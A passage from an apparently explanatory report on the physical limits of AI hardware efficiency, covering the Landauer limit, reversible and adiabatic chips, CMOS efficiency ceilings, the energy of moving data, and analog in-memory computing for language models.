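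These times are far too long for a computer, but they are long because the apparatus is large. The energy used above the limit depends on how long an erasure takes compared with the device's response time. A beam responds in milliseconds and a transistor in picoseconds, so a nanosecond is slow for a transistor. The experiments therefore don't show that a fast computer must operate far above the limit.

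### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to steps that discard information. Landauer wrote in *Information is physical* (1991) that there are "no unavoidable energy consumption requirements per step in a computer". A computer that never discards information is called reversible, because each state determines the one before it.

Landauer's 1961 paper already included a reversible substitute for the AND gate. It takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Because the gate keeps those two bits, no information is lost, and applying it again restores the original three bits.

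Landauer doubted that a useful computer could work this way, because every gate leaves behind unneeded bits. At ten bits per operation, a leading training run would leave 10^27 bits. Writing them to fresh memory only shifts where the energy is used, because that memory must first be set to zero. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows that a machine supplied with blank memory could seem to learn using almost no energy if the energy needed to prepare the memory isn't counted.

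Bennett found a way to compute without erasing intermediate bits. The computer runs the program forwards, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value. Only the input and the answer remain. Bennett notes that the reversible version need not take much more time or memory than the original. A chatbot performs about 10^14 operations to produce a reply of perhaps a few thousand bits, so almost all the erasures in AI arithmetic are avoidable in principle.

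### Recovering the charge

Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuit can also recover the energy of its signals. A chip represents a 1 by putting charge on a wire or transistor gate with capacitance C. An ordinary chip does this by suddenly connecting the wire or gate to a supply at voltage V. As the charge flows in through the circuit's resistance, R, half of CV² turns to heat. The other half turns to heat when the chip later drains the charge to ground.

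An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually instead. The supply is then never much higher than the voltage already on the wire, so little energy turns to heat, and lowering the supply again draws the charge back out. If each ramp takes a time t that is long compared with RC, the loss is:

energy lost per ramp ≈ CV² × RC / t

When t is 20 times RC, the circuit loses a tenth as much energy as an ordinary one, and doubling t halves the loss. Adiabatic circuits need reversible logic because the supply can recover a charge smoothly only if the circuit still records whether the charge is there.

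An adiabatic chip that runs ten times slower uses a tenth of the energy per operation, but matching the original output takes ten times as many chips. AI work divides easily among many chips, which is why Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising use of reversible computing. With a fixed power supply, total computation grows with the square root of the number of chips, so 100 times as many adiabatic chips would do ten times as much computation.

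This isn't worth doing while chips cost much more than power. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity a Rubin GPU itself uses costs about 18 cents an hour, or 5% of the $3.57 an hour it costs to own and operate the GPU. Buying ten times as many chips to save most of that 5% makes sense only if a developer can't get more power at any reasonable price, or if chips become far cheaper.

Leakage limits how much energy slowing down can save. Transistors pass a little current even when they are off, so a slower operation loses more energy to leakage. Frank and Edwards modelled this trade-off using the chip industry's roadmap. In their model, adiabatic circuits did up to 21 times as much computation as ordinary ones for the same power and chip area at standard voltages, and nearly 400 times as much at the best voltage.

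Those gains come at very low power. The 21-fold gain is for chips that draw 0.18 watts per square centimetre, while an H100 draws nearly 500 times as much. To match an ordinary chip running at the H100's power density, an adiabatic one would need roughly 23 times the area. Frank and Edwards argue that manufacturers could provide this area by stacking many layers of circuits, which cool-running chips would allow.

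Igor Markov objects in his review *Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (2014) that wires and their amplifiers use 30–60% of a chip's energy. A wire only moves information, so it is already logically reversible, and better logic wouldn't reduce its losses. If those losses stayed the same, even gates that used no energy would make the chip at most 1.7 to 3.3 times as efficient. The objection is weaker against adiabatic circuits, which also recover charge from the wires, but it still holds for any memory, network link or long wire that works conventionally.

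### What test chips have recovered

Most of the evidence for large gains comes from simulation. Michael Frank's group at Sandia designed adiabatic circuits for the laboratory's own decades-old 350- and 180-nanometre processes, and sent a test chip for manufacture in August 2020. In simulations, simple circuits that pass bits along a chain lost as little as a few attojoules (10^-18 joules) per transistor, roughly a thousand times the Landauer limit.

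The clock is a harder problem. The rising and falling supply voltage also acts as the clock, and the circuit that generates it has to recover the returning energy and reuse it. Any energy this circuit loses reduces the savings. Frank's group invented a resonator for this purpose, which stores energy as a pendulum does. It lost only about 0.2% of its energy per cycle in simulations with a simple load, but as of 2023 the group had not yet built a prototype.

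Vaire Computing, a London start-up where Frank now works, has built such a system. Its Ice River chip is the first to contain both reversible logic and a resonant power supply, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip runs at 500 megahertz, with an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. A factor of 1.41 means 29% less energy, which fits the roughly 30% reduction reported in TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*.

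The adder is the fairer test because it does arithmetic, and its 1.41-fold gain is what AI chips achieve in about a year of ordinary progress. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had focused mostly on the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised, so later chips should do better. Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples, which also cites theoretical estimates of gains up to 4,000-fold. The measured gain supports the principle but is about three orders of magnitude below the highest of those estimates.

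### Colder chips

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so it is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at room temperature (300 kelvin). But the heat has to be moved back up to room temperature, and even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work for each joule it removes at 4 kelvin. Adding the original joule makes 75, which brings the total back to the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators at 4 kelvin need several hundred joules of work per joule removed.

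Cold chips can still use less energy than present ones, which operate far above the limit. Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance and can switch with very little energy. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that switches at −269°C using about five times the Landauer limit for that temperature. The claimed advantage over today's chips is a factor of a million before counting the energy used for refrigeration. If the refrigerator uses 300 joules for each joule of heat it removes, the advantage falls to a factor of about 3,000.

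That would still be a very large gain, but it is for a single memory bit. A computer also needs logic, wiring and links to the outside, all of which add heat that the refrigerator must remove. Markov describes earlier superconducting circuits that used less than the Landauer limit per operation because they were reversible. They apparently couldn't be scaled up, and Markov judged them no more practical than ordinary superconducting circuits or refrigerated CMOS.

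## How far ordinary digital chips can improve

If thermal noise were the only limit, ordinary chips could become a few thousand times more efficient. But a working chip also uses energy to charge its wires and run control circuits, which lowers the limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates it at 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's Rubin chip reaches about 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/J, so efficiency could still improve roughly 300-fold. The true limit could easily be five times higher or lower, and industry roadmaps suggest that chips will approach it slowly.

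### Switches and wires

Ho and colleagues add up two costs for each operation, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = switching energy + wire energy

switching energy = energy per switch × number of switches

wire energy = capacitance per metre × average wire length × number of wires × voltage²

For each quantity they give a range for the best value that chips could eventually reach:

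| Quantity | Optimistic end | Pessimistic end |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 joules | 10^-18 joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 farads | 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| Average wire length | 12.5 nanometres | 190 nanometres |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 volts | 0.6 volts |

The estimated energy per switch is the Landauer limit raised by one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. The optimistic end of that range, about 7 kT, is probably too low for dependable logic, because thermal noise would flip roughly one signal in a thousand.

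The number of switches comes from a published circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers using 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300 to allow for a tighter design. In practical chips, only about a tenth of the transistors switch in each clock cycle, which gives 30 switches. The pessimistic estimate assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits multiply the total by ten. The H100 has a similar overhead, with roughly ten times as many transistors per 16-bit operation as a bare multiplier needs.

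A wire's capacitance, the amount of charge it holds at a given voltage, has stayed near 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre since at least 2007. Thinning the wire lowers its capacitance slightly but raises its resistance faster, which slows the signal. Replacing the insulation between wires with empty space would cut capacitance by a factor of four at most, so the tenfold cut at the optimistic end is generous.

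The average wire is now about 240 nanometres long, or five times the gate pitch, which is the spacing between neighbouring transistors. Ho and colleagues assume the same ratio at a pitch of 38 nanometres, an industry forecast for 2037, and at 2.5 nanometres, near the smallest width a transistor might ever have. They also assume that each switch charges one wire.

Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. In theory a transistor can work at 0.036 volts, but it would then carry only four times as much current when on as when off, which is too small a difference for complex logic. In studies of multipliers and other circuits, total energy was lowest at around 0.2 volts.

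Transistors also leak current when they are off. The 80 billion transistors in an H100 would waste about 520 watts this way if they were the older flat kind. In the 2010s chipmakers adopted FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, and these reduce the waste to about a hundredth of a watt. Ho and colleagues calculate that it could fall below 25 millionths of a watt, far less than switching and wires would use in all but the most optimistic cases, so they leave leakage out.

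That argument is weakest at very low voltages, where circuits run slowly and so leak current for longer during each operation. Because of this leakage, total energy stops falling near 0.2 volts, so the results that depend on running at 0.1 volts are doubtful.

### From ranges to a ceiling

Nobody knows where in each range the best achievable value lies, so Ho and colleagues pick a random value for every quantity, calculate the energy per operation, and repeat this many times. They sample on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 30 and 300 switches is as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. In some samples, quantities such as voltage and wire length rise or fall together, in case those quantities are linked.

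The results have a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J and a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. About two-thirds should therefore fall between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J. Most of the spread comes from the number of switches, which ranges over two orders of magnitude and affects both sources of energy use.

The paper gives the range for wires alone as 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP/J, but multiplying its stated bounds gives 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The printed upper end is therefore ten times too low. The paper's discussion of leakage uses the correct value, roughly 10^19.

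The error barely affects the main result, because the average comes from sampling the individual quantities. Repeating the sampling with the stated ranges again gives about 5 × 10^15. The error does affect the best case, where the printed figures give wires and transistors almost the same limit. With the correct figure, transistor switching sets the tighter limit, at 1.1 × 10^18. In the middle of the ranges, wires and transistors use nearly equal amounts of energy.

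### The precision assumption

The ceiling is for 4-bit numbers, but the H100 has no 4-bit mode. To compare the two, Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, as it does in long multiplication. Under this assumption, a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the 16-bit ceiling is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12.

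Multiplication comes close to this rule. In *Hurdles on the road to AGI*, the computer scientist John Hennessy (2026) lists 1.1 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and 3.7 for a 32-bit one, a ratio of 3.4 where the square rule predicts 4. The energy used by addition grows roughly in proportion to the number of bits, with a 32-bit addition using only about 3.3 times as much as an 8-bit one. The same is true of moving numbers, because a number with half as many bits needs half as many wires. A chip does all three, so it should gain less from low precision than the square rule predicts.

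Rubin does gain less than the square rule predicts. Nvidia lists its speed, without skipping any zeros, as 4 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits and 35 × 10^15 at 4 bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 only doubles the speed, where the rule predicts a fourfold gain at the same power, and going from 16 bits to 4 multiplies it by 8.75 instead of 16. These ratios also depend on how much circuitry Nvidia gave each format, so they are only a rough test of the energy involved.

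Applying the square rule to the H100 gives a hypothetical 4-bit efficiency of 2.3 × 10^13 FLOP/J. Rubin, which is two generations newer, achieves 1.5 × 10^13 at its 2,300-watt setting, and would reach only 1.9 × 10^13 even if it ran just as fast at 1,800 watts. The square rule therefore overstates the H100's 4-bit efficiency, and the 207-fold figure understates how far real chips are from the 4-bit ceiling. Rubin's ratio of 8.75 would instead give the H100 about 380-fold headroom.

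### The headroom in 2026

Rubin's headroom depends on which precision is used for the comparison:

| Precision | Rubin at 2,300 watts, FLOP/J | Ceiling, FLOP/J | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | about 170x |
| 8-bit | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | about 150x |
| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | about 310x |

The 4-bit row is the most reliable because it needs no conversion. At 1,800 watts, its headroom would be about 240-fold, again assuming the same speed. The uncertainty in the ceiling is much larger than this difference: one standard deviation either way gives a range of 60-fold to 1,500-fold.

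Ho and colleagues calculate that, even at the lower, 16-bit ceiling, energy equal to the world's primary energy use in 2021 would support a training run of about 10^35 operations. That is a billion times as many as in a recent leading run.

If efficiency keeps improving at the recent rate of 40% a year, a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years and a 310-fold gain about 17, so chips would reach the ceiling in the early 2040s. If the ceiling is five times higher or lower, that date moves by about five years. The US Department of Energy's EES2 programme aims for a similar pace, a 1,000-fold gain over two decades, or 41% a year (Kaarsberg, 2024). A gain that large is well above the middle estimate for ordinary chips, so achieving it would probably require other kinds of hardware.

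The later gains may come more slowly than the trend suggests. One of the largest past gains came from spreading instruction overhead over more arithmetic, and Dally's figures show that little of that overhead is left to cut. Hennessy also judges that the easy gains in specialised AI chips have been "largely harvested".

Most of the remaining room for improvement is in reducing the energy used per switch. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch in each cycle, each 16-bit operation takes about 15,000 switches, and each switch uses 48 attojoules, counting wires and everything else on the chip. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, the same operation takes 4,800 switches at 0.7 attojoules each. Using fewer switches would therefore improve efficiency by a factor of three, and using less energy per switch would improve it by a factor of nearly 70.

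### What the roadmaps forecast

The chip industry forecasts far smaller cuts in the energy per switch. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) is a 15-year forecast by engineers from chip companies and universities. Its target is to cut the energy per switch by more than 30% with each new generation of manufacturing. But IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) forecasts an average cut of only about 11%, because voltage and capacitance have almost stopped falling. At that rate, the energy per switch would roughly halve over the six generations from 2020 to 2034.

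The outlook in the 2022 edition is no better. Frank and Lewis (2022), in *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing*, read it as implying a twofold gain by 2037. They calculate that by then the gate energy for each current-carrying channel will be about 80 kT, less than three times the level at which thermal noise starts to matter.

Newer evidence supports this. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Belgian research centre imec expects the gate pitch to fall from 48 nanometres now to 42 in about 2030, stay there until the mid-2030s, and reach 39 in 2038. Chipmakers can still pack logic more tightly by making each block of transistors shorter, which would reduce its area by a factor of about 3.2 by 2038. If wires shrink in proportion, they would become about 1.8 times shorter, but the middle of Ho and colleagues'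 range requires a factor of five. *Interconnects Beyond Copper* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026), a review of the industry's main research conference, says that improvements in scaling and power have "slowed to a crawl".

In Ho and colleagues' model, the pessimistic values for wire capacitance, length and voltage all match the 2022 roadmap's forecasts for 2037. Those values give a ceiling of 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/J, or 16 times Rubin's efficiency, with 300 wires per operation, but only 1.6 times Rubin's with 3,000. So if the roadmap is right, chips in 2037 could still be an order of magnitude more efficient than Rubin, but mostly because designers had found ways to use fewer switches per operation.

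One forecast that chips will stop improving even sooner has little bearing on AI. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* fits a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and assumes that transistors can't shrink much below a nanometre. It predicts that speed will level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second. Rubin's ordinary 32-bit speed, 1.3 × 10^14, is already in that range, but its special circuits for multiplying matrices make its 4-bit speed 270 times higher. The model leaves out both these circuits and 3D stacking, and it forecasts speed rather than efficiency.

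### Is the floor already close?

Some critics think wires leave far less room for improvement than Ho and colleagues estimate. They think a transistor and its local wiring can't use much less than 2 attojoules per switch. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, draws 450 watts and has 76 billion transistors running at about 2.2 gigahertz. If half of them switch in each cycle, each uses about 5 attojoules per switch. Under the critics' limit, reducing that energy could improve efficiency by less than a factor of three.

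The result depends heavily on what fraction of transistors switch in each cycle. If only a tenth do, as Ho and colleagues assume, each switch uses 27 attojoules and the possible gain rises to 13-fold. Companies rarely publish this fraction for their chips, so measurements that could confirm it are hard to find.

Low-power chips are evidence against the 2-attojoule floor. A similar estimate for a recent phone chip, which has 16 billion transistors and draws about 3.6 watts, gives roughly 0.5 attojoules per switch. Shankar (2023) gives 0.36 attojoules for the latest processors, within Ho and colleagues' range for the eventual limit. If Shankar's figure is an average over all of a chip's transistors, including idle ones, the energy per actual switch could be ten times higher. Even so, the floor looks too high for low-power chips.

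Phone chips do better partly because they run at lower voltages. DeHon (2022) explains in a lecture that lowering the voltage reduces switching energy but makes the chip slower and increases the energy lost to leakage. The most efficient voltage is therefore well below the fastest one. AI chip makers often choose speed over efficiency. *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Nvidia raised Rubin's power rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to stay ahead of a rival AMD chip.

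A developer who is short of power can reverse that choice. Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts for each GPU and its share of everything else. A GPU running at maximum power would leave only 200 watts for cooling, networks and other processors, which need far more, so the GPUs would have to run well below their maximum. The developer can get this kind of gain immediately, without new technology, but has to buy more chips to do the same work.

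### The energy of moving data

Ho and colleagues count only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, but longer wires use much more energy. By their figures, present chips use about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, 0.6 picojoules to send one bit across the chip, and 5 picojoules to read one bit from memory. Fetching one 16-bit number from memory therefore uses as much energy as about 500 operations.

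AI chips compensate for this by using each number many times after fetching it. Reading a 4-bit weight takes about 20 picojoules and a 4-bit operation on Rubin takes about 0.066, so the chip has to use the weight in about 300 operations before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the fetch. At the ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J, it would have to use the weight in more than 90,000 operations. Few workloads reuse weights that much, especially when each user wants a fast reply and batches are small. Unless memory improves as well, most of the 300-fold gain in arithmetic efficiency would do little to reduce the energy needed to run a model.

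### Routes still open

Lowering the voltage offers the largest gain, because wire energy depends on the square of the voltage. Going from 0.7 to 0.3 volts would cut that energy by a factor of more than five. Manufacturers are moving in this direction. Lammers reports in the trade magazine *Semiconductor Digest* that transistors in TSMC's new N2 process perform especially well below 0.6 volts.

Lowering the voltage much further is difficult because of how transistors work. Bits&Chips' *Nanowire transistor escapes the Boltzmann tyranny* explains that an ordinary transistor needs at least 60 millivolts at its gate to change the current tenfold. A 10,000-fold difference between on and off therefore takes at least 240 millivolts. A wire could carry a reliable signal at less than a millivolt, so wires use a lot of energy mostly because the transistors they switch need a higher voltage. *The Incredible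 Shrinking Transistor* calls for a new kind of transistor that works below 300 millivolts at an acceptable speed. The nanowire transistor in the Bits&Chips article gets below the 60-millivolt limit in the laboratory, but a chip would need billions of these transistors working reliably.

Stacking circuits in three dimensions shortens the wires. Memory chips are already stacked, and Hennessy notes that stacked memory uses a quarter as much power per access as ordinary modules. Imec expects chipmakers to start placing one type of transistor on top of the other in logic chips in about 2033. It also plans to replace silicon channels with materials a few atoms thick, which would allow shorter transistors.

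Heat is the main obstacle to stacking logic, because each added layer produces more heat without adding surface area to remove it. IRDS forecast that the throughput of a fixed-size processor chip would rise 14-fold between 2020 and 2034 if engineers solved the heat problem, but only 3.8-fold if they didn't. Stacking helps most when the circuits already use little energy, so its benefits depend partly on progress in lowering voltage.

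Better insulation would also reduce the energy that wires use, but the best insulating materials are porous and tend to crack or peel during manufacturing. The main alternative is to leave air gaps between the wires.

Using fewer bits per number would raise the limit on efficiency. Going from 4 bits to 2 would cut the energy per operation by a factor of four under the square rule, or by about two if the gain matched Rubin's from 8 bits to 4. This helps only if models still work well when each number can take just four values.

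## Analog chips and computing inside memory

Analog in-memory computing saves the energy used to fetch weights by multiplying inside the memory, with electric currents in place of binary numbers. In simulations, analog designs use 40 to 70,000 times less energy than GPUs. Laboratory hardware reaches 4 to 21 trillion operations per joule, which is close to Rubin's peak, but on neural networks far smaller than a language model. Replacing a data centre's GPUs with such chips would probably let it generate 1.3 to 2 times as much language-model text per megawatt. A tenfold gain would also require better servers and networking equipment.

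### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

Most AI arithmetic consists of multiplying a matrix of weights by a vector of inputs. An analog array has a memory cell wherever a row wire crosses a column wire, and each cell stores a weight as its conductance, or how easily it lets current through. The inputs arrive as voltages on the row wires. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, so each cell multiplies an input by a weight. The currents from all the cells in a column flow into the same wire, which adds these products together.

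Suppose a two-by-two grid has these conductances, in microsiemens:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 4 |

With 0.1 volts on row 1 and 0.2 volts on row 2, the column currents in microamps are:

column 1 = 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4

column 2 = 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.1

All four multiplications and both additions happen at once, and the weights stay where they are. An IBM array from 2023 with 512 rows and 512 columns does 262,144 multiplications this way in 256 billionths of a second. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually give each weight at least two cells and subtract one current from the other.

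Several kinds of memory cell can hold a range of conductances. Phase-change cells switch between a glassy state and a crystalline one. Flash cells, the kind in phones and solid-state drives, trap electric charge. Memristors are resistors whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Many are made of a metal oxide in which a strong voltage forms a conducting path. Engineers call memory built from these resistive RAM, or ReRAM.

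### Where the savings go

The rest of the computer is digital, so every row needs a converter to turn numbers into voltages and every column needs one to turn currents back into numbers. A taller column spreads the energy used by its output converter over more multiplications. But longer wires have more resistance, which weakens the signal, and a longer sum needs a more precise converter. The exact sum of 512 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights can take 21 bits, while practical converters keep about four to eight.

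When thermal noise is the limit, each extra bit of precision roughly quadruples the energy used by an analog circuit's converters. The energy of a digital multiplication grows only with the square of the number of bits, so analog circuits are most competitive at low precision.

The cells are also inexact. Programming a cell never gives quite the intended conductance, each reading adds noise, and the conductance drifts over time. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulated these errors for ReRAM arrays with 6-bit converters. In the simulation, the accuracy of Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, had fallen from 74.4% to 27.0% one day after programming.

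Karfakis and Gupta recovered most of the lost accuracy without retraining the model. One unusually large weight forces all the others in an array into a small part of the conductance range, where the same noise does more damage. They stored a mathematically rotated version of the matrix, which spread large values over many cells, and undid the rotation digitally. They also subtracted the average input before the analog step. These changes raised Phi-4's accuracy to 72.2%.

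Retraining is the more common remedy for analog noise. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, trained two small language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, to tolerate it. The retrained models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights, so noise looks manageable, at least in simulation and for models of this size.

The problems with writing to memory devices are harder to fix. *New computer chip material inspired by the human brain*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a memristor that has hundreds of distinct levels and switches with very little current, but survives only tens of thousands of writes and holds its state for about a day. Making it requires 700°C, which is too hot for standard chip manufacturing.

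These cells are slow to write and wear out with repeated writes, which rules them out for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. For every token, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in a cache that it reads each time it produces another token. If the cache held the latest 1,024 tokens and the model ran at 100 tokens per second, each cell would be rewritten about every ten seconds. A cell that survived 50,000 writes would wear out within a week. Most analog designs therefore use digital circuits for attention.

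That leaves out a large share of the work. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, adds about 65,000 numbers to the cache for every token, so after about 120,000 tokens the cache holds as many numbers as the model has weights. A chip can read a weight once for many users, but each user has a separate cache. If 100 users share each read, and the weights and cache use the same precision, reading a user's cache takes more energy than that user's share of reading the weights once the conversation passes about 1,200 tokens.

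### What built chips have achieved

IBM has published some of the most complete hardware results. Its 2023 speech-recognition chip has 35 million phase-change cells in 34 arrays, or tiles. The whole chip sustained 12.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced by the science blogger Brian Wang. A single tile reached 20 × 10^12, so the chip lost over a third of that efficiency to moving data between tiles and running the supporting circuits. The largest network IBM ran on this hardware had 45 million weights spread over five chips. A second IBM chip from that year matched the accuracy of ordinary software on a translation task, but *Analogue in-memory computing coming of age* notes that running a complete workload on such a chip needs further advances.

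IBM's newest design, developed with the memory maker Micron, bonds a logic chip to a wafer of stacked flash memory (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *3D-NAND-CIM*). The prototype holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, over 70 times as many as the 2023 speech chip. At that density, Llama 3.1 8B would fit on about 16 square centimetres of silicon.

The team loaded an image-recognition network with 11 million weights onto the chip. The chip did the multiplications by stored weights, and ordinary software did everything else. On a test with ten types of object, accuracy was 95.96%, compared with 96.39% when the network ran entirely in software. On a harder test with 100 types, it was 76.57%, compared with 79.8% in software. The analog errors were about as large as those from storing the weights with between three and four bits of precision.

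A tile of the flash chip reaches 4.2 × 10^12 operations per joule, about half of Rubin's 8-bit peak. The converters, drivers and control circuits take up 5 square millimetres, while the memory takes up only 0.25. Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink the surrounding circuits considerably, because the prototype includes extra features for testing. The prototype's logic also uses a 14-nanometre process, several generations behind Rubin's.

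Peak figures hide the main advantage of analog chips, because a GPU's peak leaves out most of the energy for fetching weights. Each fetched weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a 20-picojoule fetch adds 10 picojoules to each operation if only one token uses it. If n users' tokens share the fetch, Rubin's energy is roughly:

energy per 4-bit operation = 0.066 + 10/n picojoules

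IBM's 2023 speech chip uses about 0.081 picojoules per operation however few users there are:

| Tokens sharing each weight | Rubin, picojoules per operation | Analog chip's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 125x |
| 10 | 1.1 | 13x |
| 100 | 0.17 | 2x |
| 1,000 | 0.076 | about 0.9x |

These figures are idealised and cover only the weight layers, but they show how the same chip can look 100 times better than a GPU or slightly worse. Large data centres use large batches, which puts them towards the bottom of the table. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, which moves the data centres back up. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token, so in a batch of 1,000 tokens each weight is used for only about 55 tokens on average, and the analog advantage is about threefold.

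The table assumes that the arrays hold the whole model. Smaller arrays have to reload weights. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) explains that they still keep most of the efficiency gain when the model processes a prompt, because each loaded weight is applied to many tokens at once. When the model generates its reply, moving the weights can cancel much of the energy saving.

### Simulated language models

Nobody has reported running a modern language model entirely on analog arrays. Karfakis and Gupta cite system simulations in which analog chips are 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100, for models that fit in the arrays. The A100 dates from 2020, and if GPU efficiency improves 40% a year, a 2026 GPU would be 7.5 times as efficient. Analog chips would then be 5 to 19 times as efficient as the 2026 GPU.

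The simulated gain is larger for mixture-of-experts models. *Efficient Scaling of Large Language Models with Mixture of Experts* (Büchel, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1,000 times the A100's energy efficiency but only six times its throughput. The same correction for age reduces the efficiency gain to about 130 times. These models suit stacked memory because most of their weights are idle at any moment, and idle flash cells use almost no power.

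*Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that computes attention in arrays of gain cells, which store each number as charge on a tiny capacitor. Gain cells are quick to write and don't wear out easily, but in the standard version the charge leaks away within milliseconds. The design avoids most converters by passing results between arrays as pulses of varying length.

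In circuit simulations, the design used 70,000 times less energy than an H100 and was 100 times faster, counting only the attention computation. A version of GPT-2 (a 2019 model with 124 million parameters) that used this form of attention averaged 41.8% on language tests, compared with 43.0% for the original.

The H100 is a weak baseline here. One attention head, the unit that does one set of comparisons, needs about 262,000 operations per token with a 1,024-token window. The analog circuit uses 6.1 billionths of a joule for these, so it performs 4.3 × 10^13 operations per joule. If it is 70,000 times more efficient than the H100, then the H100 performed only 6 × 10^8 operations per joule, less than 1/2,000 of its 16-bit peak. The test ran a 12-head attention layer, which was probably far too little work to keep the GPU busy.

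A busy H100 would still use much more energy than the analog circuit. Reading the head's keys and values from memory at 16 bits each takes about 10 millionths of a joule, or 1,700 times what the analog circuit uses. With a 4-bit cache, the ratio would be about 430. Digital control circuits account for two-thirds of the analog design's energy, so better gain cells alone could make it at most 1.5 times as efficient.

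Space is a bigger problem, because each head occupies half a square millimetre for 1,024 tokens, and GPT-2's 144 heads therefore need 72 square millimetres. At 100,000 tokens, one user's conversation with this very small model would need about 7,000 square millimetres. Stacking the cells in layers would reduce the area, and so would sharing keys and values between heads, as newer models do.

| Hardware | Task and model size | Energy result | What the figure covers |
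|---|---|---|---|
| IBM phase-change chip, 2023 | Speech recognition, 45 million weights | 12.4 × 10^12 operations per joule | Whole chip, measured |
| IBM–Micron flash, 2026 | Image recognition, 11 million weights | 4.2 × 10^12 operations per joule | Tile, measured |
| Analog arrays cited by Karfakis and Gupta | Models that fit in the arrays | 40–140x the A100 | System, simulated |
| IBM stacked memory, 2025 | Mixture-of-experts language models | About 1,000x the A100 | Abstract system, simulated |
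| Gain cells, 2025 | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 70,000x the H100 | Attention circuit, simulated |

### Training on analog hardware

Training is harder for analog chips because it changes every weight at every step, often over hundreds of thousands of steps. Most of these changes are tiny, and a cell with 16 levels can't record a change smaller than one level. According to the survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), training is also more sensitive than inference to numerical error and drift.

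One approach is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional weights, a method called LoRA. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) used LoRA to adapt Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, adding up small updates until the total was large enough to write to a cell. The paper's method improved results under several kinds of analog noise, but it adapts a finished model rather than training a new one.

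IBM has also trained a network on a real ReRAM array. *Transfer learning on edge using 14nm CMOS compatible ReRAM array* reports that the network in the hardware test classified compressed images of handwritten digits, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, and that a larger vision model was tested only in simulation. These tests were far smaller than a training run of 10^26 operations.

### Letting physics do the computation

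Some chip designers want to stop reproducing ordinary arithmetic. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025) argue in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* that digital chips waste energy forcing circuits to behave predictably. Real circuits have memory, influence each other in both directions and fluctuate at random. A chip that used this behaviour could multiply with only a handful of components, while a digital chip needs tens to hundreds of transistors. The difficulty is finding useful algorithms that match what the circuit naturally does.

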